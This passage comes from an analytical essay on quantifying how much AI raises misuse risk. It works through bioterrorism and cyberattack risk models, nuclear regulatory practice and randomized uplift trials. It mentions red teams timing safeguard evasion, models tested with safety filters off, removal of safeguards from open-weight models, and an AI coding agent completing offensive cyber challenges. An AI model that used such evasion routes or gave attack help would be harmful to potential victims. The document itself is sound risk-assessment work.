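The increase is 0.006 if N is 30, 0.002 if N is 10, and 0.018 if N is 90. It is always positive, and the ratio is always 1.2.

If the computer draws N separately for each world, it might draw 90 attempts without AI and 10 with it, which gives 0.09 and 0.012 successful attacks. The difference is −0.078, so AI appears to prevent attacks. If N has a log-normal distribution, about 42% of the differences will be negative.

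Simulation specialists avoid this with "common random numbers." To compare two shop checkout layouts, they send the same simulated customers through both. Otherwise, one layout might look better only because fewer customers happened to arrive. In the attack example, separate draws would need 61 times as many runs as shared draws to estimate the average increase with the same precision.

In the shop example, sharing the customers only saves computing time, but N in the risk model is a real quantity that the analyst doesn't know. Drawing it twice treats it as two separate quantities. The average increase will still be right after enough runs, but the range around it will be much too wide.

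Sharing N doesn't remove errors in the success rates. If the analyst estimates the two rates separately, each with a 90% range that extends by a factor of two in both directions, about 38% of the differences would be negative even with N shared. SaferAI's cyber models are exposed to this kind of error because their baselines are estimated separately. A safer design starts with one uncertain success rate without AI and multiplies it by an uncertain ratio, which experts can estimate directly.

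### A model of attackers' time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes a model with several shared parameters. The paper considers a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts only attempts that take more than two weeks.

Let a be the expected number of attempts a year, D the expected damage from a success, and f(t) the distribution of the time that novices spend on an attempt. Two curves, p_none(t) and p_post(t), give the chance of success after time t without the assistant and with the safeguarded assistant. The uplift, in expected annual damage, is

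U = a × D × ∫ [p_post(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

(The paper's own formula for the risk without the assistant contains the curve for an assistant without safeguards, evidently by mistake.)

This table gives an invented example with only three possible lengths of attempt.

| Time spent | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | Success with the safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.2% |
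| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 2% |
| 12 months | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| Average | | 0.8% | 1.52% |

With 10 attempts a year, the assistant adds 0.072 successful attacks. If there are really 20 attempts, the increase doubles, but the ratio stays at 1.9. An error in D has the same effect on expected damage.

An error in the time distribution cancels less completely. Suppose 80% of novices give up after one month, 15% after three, and 5% continue for a year. The average chance of success is then 0.40% without AI and 0.86% with it. The difference falls from 0.72 to 0.46 percentage points per attempt, and the ratio rises to 2.15.

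The model derives the curve for the safeguarded assistant from a third curve, p_pre(t), for the same assistant without safeguards. The developer pays a red team, a group of testers who try to get harmful answers past the safeguards, and records how long they take. The model adds this time to the novice's attempt. For example, a novice might reach a 4% chance of success after three months with an unrestricted assistant. If evading the safeguards takes another two months, the novice needs five months to reach 4%, and many novices will have given up by then.

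An error in p_pre therefore affects the estimated risk both with and without safeguards, so it partly cancels when the developer calculates how much the safeguards help. It doesn't cancel in the uplift, because experts estimate p_none separately. The developer could also link the p_pre and p_none curves. The model assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, so experts could estimate p_none and then estimate how much faster a novice would progress with the assistant.

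In the proposed procedure, surveyed experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the time distribution and p_none. Experts also use capability tests to help estimate p_pre and the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day. The time needed to evade the safeguards comes mainly from the red team's results.

None of the values describes a real assistant. In one simulation, a method for defeating all the safeguards suddenly becomes available, and the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit. The paper uses this result to argue that a one-month response would be fast enough, but the three-month figure comes from example settings and the one-month figure is arbitrary. The paper describes the whole calculation as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters."

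The paper also admits that some of its assumptions are false, but argues that developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. In an uplift estimate, overstating a novice's chance of success without the assistant would make the uplift too small. A cautious developer therefore has to set p_none low and p_pre high, which makes the two errors add up instead of canceling.

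### Righetti's bioterrorism model

The PDF of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* applies one equation to both worlds and fills it with actual estimates. Righetti multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory
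- the rate at which such people try
- the chance that an attack causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
- the number of deaths in such an epidemic

He estimates the first four separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else. The AI scenario assumes that AI enables another 10% of the science graduates to make an influenza virus and helps with planning an attack. The table shows his central values, with arrows where AI changes them.

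| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Success in the laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Success outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million capable people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |

(Some of Righetti's tables label the third row as the share of people who would be caught, but his calculations use it as a success rate.)

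Multiplying these values and adding the results across groups gives an annual risk of about 0.16% without AI and 1.14% with it. Righetti's simulations give 0.15% and 1.05%. The next table shows how changing a single assumption affects the multiplied values.

| Assumption | p0 | p1 | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central values | 0.16% | 1.14% | 0.97 points | 7.0 |
| Chance of an epidemic is 10% | 0.08% | 0.57% | 0.49 points | 7.0 |
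| PhDs' attempt rate is ten times lower | 0.05% | 0.92% | 0.86 points | 17 |
| PhDs' attempt rate is ten times higher | 1.25% | 3.31% | 2.06 points | 2.7 |

Halving the chance of an epidemic halves both probabilities, so the ratio doesn't change. The PhDs' attempt rate is also the same with and without AI, but an error in it badly distorts the ratio. PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI and only a fifth of the risk with it, so the error affects p0 much more than p1. The two alternative rates in the table are the ends of Righetti's 90% range.

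Righetti estimates that AI increases the risk by about 1 percentage point, with a range from 0.1 to 10. His ranges for the two probabilities overlap considerably, from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to about 13% with it. If the two probabilities were independent and log-normal, the difference would be negative about 15% of the time. A range that stays above zero therefore makes sense only if the two probabilities share much of their uncertainty.

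The web summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives Righetti's own estimates as 0.1% and 0.6%, while the PDF's abstract gives 0.15% and 1.0%. The scenarios appear to match, since both involve a lone attacker, the same 10-point gain among science graduates, and AI that helps with planning. It is unclear which version is later, because the summary has no date. Righetti finished the PDF no earlier than October 18, 2025, when he accessed a web page it cites.

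The difference is 0.5 points in the summary and 0.85 in the PDF, which is 70% higher. The ratio is 6 in the summary and about 6.7 in the PDF, which is 11% higher. We would expect the difference to change more than the ratio if the two versions disagreed mainly about factors that multiply both probabilities.

In the PDF, 0.1% and 0.6% are instead the median estimates of 11 reviewers. The six subject-matter experts in that group had medians of 0.2% and 0.6%, which makes the ratio look less stable. Their ratio of 3 is less than half of Righetti's, partly because they expected AI to multiply the number of capable people by about 5, while he expected a factor of 11. The reviewers had also read a draft with his estimates, so the similarity between their overall medians and his results is weak support for either.

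### How nuclear regulators judge a change

US nuclear regulators have long compared two versions of one risk model. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174, a plant owner who wants to change equipment or procedures can estimate how the change would affect core damage frequency. This is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that seriously damage the core.

In an invented example, a nuclear plant's owner wants to test an emergency pump less often, which would raise the pump's chance of failing when needed from 1% to 1.5%. The plant loses normal cooling once in 100 years, and a backup system fails 1% of the time. If core damage requires all three failures, its frequency rises from 1 to 1.5 per million reactor-years. Accidents that don't involve the pump are equally frequent before and after the change, so errors in their frequencies cancel when the two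 totals are subtracted. But an error in the frequency of cooling losses changes the difference by the same proportion.

The guide's thresholds depend on the size of the increase and sometimes on the plant's total risk.

| Increase in core damage frequency per reactor-year | Normal treatment |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | The regulator considers the change, usually without requiring a figure for total risk |
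| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | The regulator considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | The regulator would not normally consider it |

The pump change falls in the lowest band. In the middle band, the owner needs estimates of both the difference and the total, and errors in the total don't cancel.

Owners compare mean values with the thresholds, so they have to account for the uncertainty in each parameter. When two identical pumps rely on the same failure data, the model should vary their failure rates together. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.3%. The chance that both pumps fail is then 5 in a million on average, while squaring the average rate of 0.2% gives only 4 in a million. Owners test doubtful modeling assumptions by rerunning the model with alternatives. The regulator doesn't treat the thresholds as sharp limits and also considers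 safety margins and backup protections. It expects owners to track the combined effect of successive changes.

This works better for pumps than for AI partly because engineers can measure how often pumps fail. The owner also knows which component will change, and later tests can show whether the estimate of the new failure rate was right. Testing a pump less often doesn't make cooling losses more common, whereas a more capable AI may attract more attackers.

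### When the AI changes a shared parameter

Holding a parameter fixed assumes that AI doesn't affect it. In the example with 30 attempts a year, suppose AI also attracts 10% more attempts. AI then adds 33 × 0.12% − 30 × 0.10%, or 0.0096 successful attacks a year, instead of 0.006. Ignoring the 10% change in attempts therefore misses more than a third of the uplift. If fear of monitoring by AI companies instead reduced attempts by 20%, AI would lower the number of successful attacks. The increase was always positive in the original example only because the analyst assumed that AI raised the success rate and didn't change the number of attempts.

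In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts, while Righetti doubles the attempt rate for science graduates and others because people who know that AI makes success more likely may be more willing to try. Without this doubling, his central values would give a with-AI risk of 0.69% instead of 1.14%, and the increase would fall from 0.97 to 0.53 percentage points. Almost half of the uplift therefore depends on his judgment about motivation.

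One of his reviewers thought attempts would become more likely in every group. Another considered raising the rates but decided this was "too speculative," and two others had similar doubts.

The two effects also reinforce each other. In Righetti's simulations, raising science graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their attempt rate to one per million leaves them below 33,000. Raising both rates results in more than 100,000 deaths a year. He warns that such interactions are hard to measure and that ignoring them could greatly understate the risk.

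Other fixed values in the model also depend on judgments about AI. For example, Righetti holds success outside the laboratory fixed by assuming that two effects cancel. AI would help people plan, but the people it newly enabled to make a virus would probably be less skilled than those who could already make one.

The number of deaths per epidemic stays the same too, unless AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. Righetti models that case separately, and in it the annual probability of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. An analyst who kept deaths per epidemic fixed would miss most of that increase.

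An analyst can allow for such effects without estimating the whole baseline twice. They can write the number of attempts with AI as N × g, where g is an uncertain multiplier that experts estimate. If g ranges from 0.8 to 1.5 in the original example, the risk ratio ranges from 0.96 to 1.8. N still cancels, and the range now extends below 1, which means AI might reduce the risk.

Adding a multiplier to every parameter would bring back much of the noise, though. Suppose the true overall ratio is 1.2, and experts' estimate of each multiplier has a 90% range that extends by a factor of 1.5 in both directions. With one such multiplier, the estimated ratio falls below 1 about 23% of the time. With six independent multipliers, this happens about 38% of the time. An analyst could first test how much the result changes when AI affects each parameter by a plausible amount, then ask experts about the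 few parameters that change it most.

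## Can measured uplift replace one of the estimates?

An uplift trial measures how much an AI changes people's chance of completing a task, which experts usually have to guess. Participants are randomly assigned to groups with or without access to the AI, so the groups differ on average only in that access, and the trial can estimate the AI's causal effect.

A trial can't measure p0 or p1 for the harm itself, because participants don't cause epidemics or rob companies. It measures how often they succeed at a task that resembles one step toward that harm. An analyst can estimate how often the step succeeds without AI, then multiply by the trial's ratio of success with AI to success without it. Suppose past incidents suggest that criminals complete a step 20% of the time, and volunteers in a trial succeed 1.4 times as often with AI (both numbers are invented). The step's success rate with AI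 is then 28%. If nothing else changes, expected harm also rises by a factor of 1.4. This method assumes that AI multiplies both groups' success rates by the same factor, but not that volunteers are as skilled as criminals.

The control group determines the baseline for the ratio. In the two main trials so far, one in biology and one in cybersecurity, the control group had no AI, so the results fit a no-AI baseline. A company deciding whether to release a new model would need a control group that used the models already available.

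### The laboratory trial

The biology trial is the one that surprised most forecasters. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. Then 76 people, chosen at random, got only the internet, and the other 77 also got models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who was in which group.

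Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the core sequence of three tasks (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with language models (5.2%). With two more successes, the language-model group would have had the higher completion rate.

Trials are subject to the same arithmetic as pairs of expert estimates. Because different people are in each group, the errors in the two success rates are independent, and their variances add up:

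standard error = √(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.052 × 0.948 / 77) ≈ 3.8 percentage points

The measured difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −9 to 6. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On this result alone, language models might have cut novices' success rate by about three-quarters, more than doubled it, or had any effect in between.

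Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If the true ratio were 1.4, each group would need about 840 people for the difference to equal two standard errors.

The trial provides much stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones. Suppose the true success rate without language models was 6.6%. Four successes in 77 would then be about 33 times as likely if the models had no effect as if they multiplied the success rate by 2.25, the ratio implied by the median forecasts. The same result would be only about twice as likely with no effect as with a multiplier of 1.4.

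To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimate that language models multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the ratio is above 1. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished the sequence, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. It would also be a mistake to apply the 1.4 to each of the three core tasks, which would give a ratio of about 2.7 for the whole sequence, because the same model puts that ratio at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

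Another result also suggested a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 stages, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the group with language models completed the stage. This could matter for a real attacker, who might have longer than eight weeks.

The participants' opinions were a poor substitute for measurement. Between the second week and the last, people without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that the models helped. An expert who has never watched a novice use a model in a laboratory may make the same mistake as the people without models.

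Results can also be quite different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compares novices with and without language models on eight sets of such tasks and reports substantial uplift. A ratio from that study might suit the planning stage of an attack, but using it for laboratory work would probably overstate the risk.

### How well did people predict the result?

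Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict both success rates. This table shows the median forecasts for two of the groups and for everyone combined. The uplift in each row is the difference or ratio between the two medians.

| | Internet only | With language models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
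| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.25 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The virologists were the least accurate on each success rate. Their estimates were 23 points too high for the internet group and 35 points too high for the group with language models, while the superforecasters' were about 1 and 11 points too high. But the virologists were almost as accurate about the difference between the two rates, missing it by 11 points compared with the superforecasters' 9. Most of the virologists' error came from overestimating novices in general, which raised both estimates and canceled in the subtraction. The virologists' ratio of the two rates, 1.3, was closer to the trial's result than the superforecasters' 2.0.

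Superforecasters were much better at predicting how few novices would succeed, but only slightly better at predicting how much AI would add. The groups were also small. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, superforecasters had the lowest median in more than 75% of the samples, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. None of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant at the 5% level.

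Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may help more than subject knowledge in predicting a trial. Virologists, who find the work routine, may also forget how hard it is for a beginner. Or superforecasters may expect less of AI in general, which happened to be right in this case.

Evidence from an earlier tournament fits that last explanation. In 2022, superforecasters and experts predicted how well language models would score on three benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave the scores the models achieved probabilities of 7% to 20%, while experts gave them 21% to 44%. Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from the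 tournament. An organizer who picked only superforecasters because of the laboratory trial might therefore get worse forecasts of the next model's abilities.

### From success at a task to harm

After learning the result, respondents lowered their median forecast of a large outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Respondents also came to agree more on how the risk would change with future trial results, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so the trial may not be the only cause.

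Parry and colleagues also asked people how their forecasts would change if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models and got a different result. If 5% of novices succeeded with the internet only and 25% with language models, the median forecast of a large outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecast risk would therefore slightly more than double if language models increased laboratory success fivefold.

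A simple model shows what these answers imply. Suppose a share f of the outbreak risk comes from novices and rises in proportion to their success, while the rest doesn't change. If AI multiplies novices' success by R, total risk is multiplied by

(1 − f) + f × R = 1 + f × (R − 1)

With R = 5 and a rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, f is about one-third. Forecasters also considered a case in which 50% of novices succeeded, and their median forecast was 1.3%. Raising the success rate from 5% to 50% makes R = 10, which gives f = 0.37. The two answers are consistent and suggest that forecasters attribute about two-thirds of the risk to something other than novices. That is plausible, since the question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and skilled people can cause either.

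Under this model, the trial's estimate of 1.4 for a typical task would imply a rise in outbreak risk of about 14%, from 0.3% to 0.34%. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 would imply a change between a 9% decrease and a 54% increase. Multiplying the entire 0.3% by 1.4 would give 0.42%, which overstates the increase threefold.

The trial replaces a guess about how much AI helps novices with a measurement, but f, the estimate of how much novices matter to the probability of harm, is still an opinion. Because f comes from a conditional question, it may also include the effects of other changes that respondents expect to accompany a more useful AI.

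Even with a measured ratio in Righetti's bioterrorism model, most of the estimated increase in risk would still depend on his judgment. He considers a future AI that raises laboratory success elevenfold among science graduates and tenfold among people without such training. Suppose an analyst replaces those two increases with the trial's ratio of 1.42 and keeps his other central values. The annual risk with AI falls from 1.14% to 0.36%, compared with 0.16% without AI. Of the remaining increase of 0.20 percentage points, 0.12 comes from people with biology PhDs, because Righetti assumes that AI doubles their laboratory success. The trial included nobody with a biology PhD. Most of the other 0.08 points depends on his assumption that more people would attempt an attack. If the number of attempts stayed the same, the measured ratio would add less than 0.02 points.

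The trial can't replace Righetti's baseline either. He assumes that 1% of science graduates could make a virus without AI. The internet group's 6.6% would be the wrong substitute because Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants do the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. These conditions probably raised success in both groups. If they raised it by the same factor, the ratio between the groups' success rates may still be about right.

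### The cyberattack trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND, a research organization, to run a similar trial for cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on 157 participants, ranging from novices to people with technical skills, who worked through three simulated attacks from beginning to end between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

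Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. The estimates of uplift in attack completion were generally not statistically significant.

An invented example shows why an uplift of 18 points may be too small to distinguish from zero. Suppose half the participants were novices, with about 39 novices in each group, and AI raised their completion rate from 20% to 38%. The standard error would be about 10 points, so the uplift would be slightly less than two standard errors from zero. The gap between novices' and technical participants' uplift is even less certain because it combines the errors in four success rates. Its standard error would be around 15 points, larger than the 13-point gap, so the trial is weak evidence that novices gain more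 than technical participants.

Among the people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These results weren't significant either, and they could be biased despite random assignment. If AI enabled slower people to finish, the finishers with AI would include more slow people, and the comparison would understate how much time AI saves.

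AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as "onboarding," meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. In a risk model, onboarding might affect the number of attackers or attempts as well as the probability of success. An analyst who used the trial only to adjust the success rate could miss people who, without AI, would have given up before the attack began.

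Half the participants with AI also had a model refuse a request, and 40% of them needed at least three follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with safeguards, while the laboratory trial measured it with the safety filters off. A ratio measured with refusals is probably too low for an open-weight model, because attackers can remove its safeguards. If the model is closed, a ratio measured without safeguards is probably too high, unless attackers can easily get around its safeguards.

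### When the AI models are out of date

RAND published the trial in May 2026, and a follow-up in June made the trial's main result obsolete. In the follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models carry out work on a computer. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved every challenge in less than an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process got stuck.

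The follow-up had no randomized groups and no novices. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. If they are right, success on the harder attacks has risen from almost zero to almost 100%. The ratio of those rates is useless because the first is so close to zero, but the difference is close to 100 percentage points.

That still isn't the uplift in real attacks, because the challenges used vulnerable systems that nobody was defending. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may also be helping defenders, and they recommend tests in which defenders try to detect and stop the attack. Such tests would be more expensive, and their results would depend on how good the defenders were.

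The laboratory trial has the same problem with time. Anthropic and OpenAI each released new models while it was running, and participants got access to them partway through, so the "mid-2025" result averages over a changing set of models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version to prevent this, and treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration of people, tasks and AI, not about AI in general. A result for a fixed version is easier to interpret but goes out of date sooner.

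Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, discusses these limits in a post for METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models. He writes that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, whereas companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. He proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the faster benchmark tests that companies use in between. But he acknowledges that this works only if a company can reverse its decision when a trial reveals a danger, which rules out open-weight releases.

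### Would attackers do better than volunteers?

Righetti also thinks trials may underestimate what AI can do for real attackers. Many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well. For example, 40% of those with language models never uploaded an image, although a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph of an experiment. An attacker with more time might learn better techniques, and others might build tools that make the models easier to use.

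If volunteers are less determined than attackers, their success rates may be too low both with and without AI. If they are worse at using AI, only their success rate with AI is too low. That error doesn't cancel when the two rates are divided, so the measured ratio is too small.

Some of the trial's evidence goes against this explanation, at least for one task. Participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at it. But participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit. A trial could test the explanation by randomly giving some participants much more training with AI than others.

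Both trials also leave out the most skilled attackers. The laboratory trial tested only novices, and RAND's trial dealt with people below the level of expert hackers. Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure. For the most skilled attackers, an analyst still needs experts' estimates or a model's benchmark results.

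### Using trials to check risk models

Even a trial that comes too late to inform a release can show whether a method of estimating uplift works. Murray and colleagues considered using uplift trials as direct inputs to their cyber risk models, but chose benchmarks because trials are expensive and quickly go out of date. They suggested using trials to test the models instead. Before a trial's results are known, SaferAI would publish a prediction, based on its risk models, of how much AI will help the participants. They expect this to be perhaps the least noisy check available on their models.

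In December 2025 this was still a plan. RAND's trial was an obvious opportunity, but its published summary mentions no predictions from SaferAI or anyone else. The survey by Parry and colleagues comes closest, since people predicted the laboratory result in advance. But they gave their own forecasts rather than calculating them from a risk model, so the survey tested the forecasters, not a method like SaferAI's.

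Murray and colleagues say that turning a risk model into a prediction about a trial isn't always straightforward. Their models describe criminal gangs attacking defended companies, while a trial might involve students attacking a practice system. If the prediction failed, either the risk model or the translation from gangs to students could be wrong. SaferAI would therefore have to publish its reasoning about the volunteers along with the predicted number.

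Incident data could test the part that trials can't. One of SaferAI's models predicts that each ransomware gang will carry out substantially more attacks once AI can solve nearly all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues think security companies would notice the increase. But such an increase would be hard to attribute to a particular level of AI ability, because AI models improve while the attacks are happening.

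Trials are better suited to narrower disagreements. In the malware pilot, the two discussion groups' estimates for the second-easiest task were about 40% and 27.5%. A trial of a similar task with a 25% success rate without AI would need about 110 people with AI and 110 without to put those two estimates two standard errors apart.
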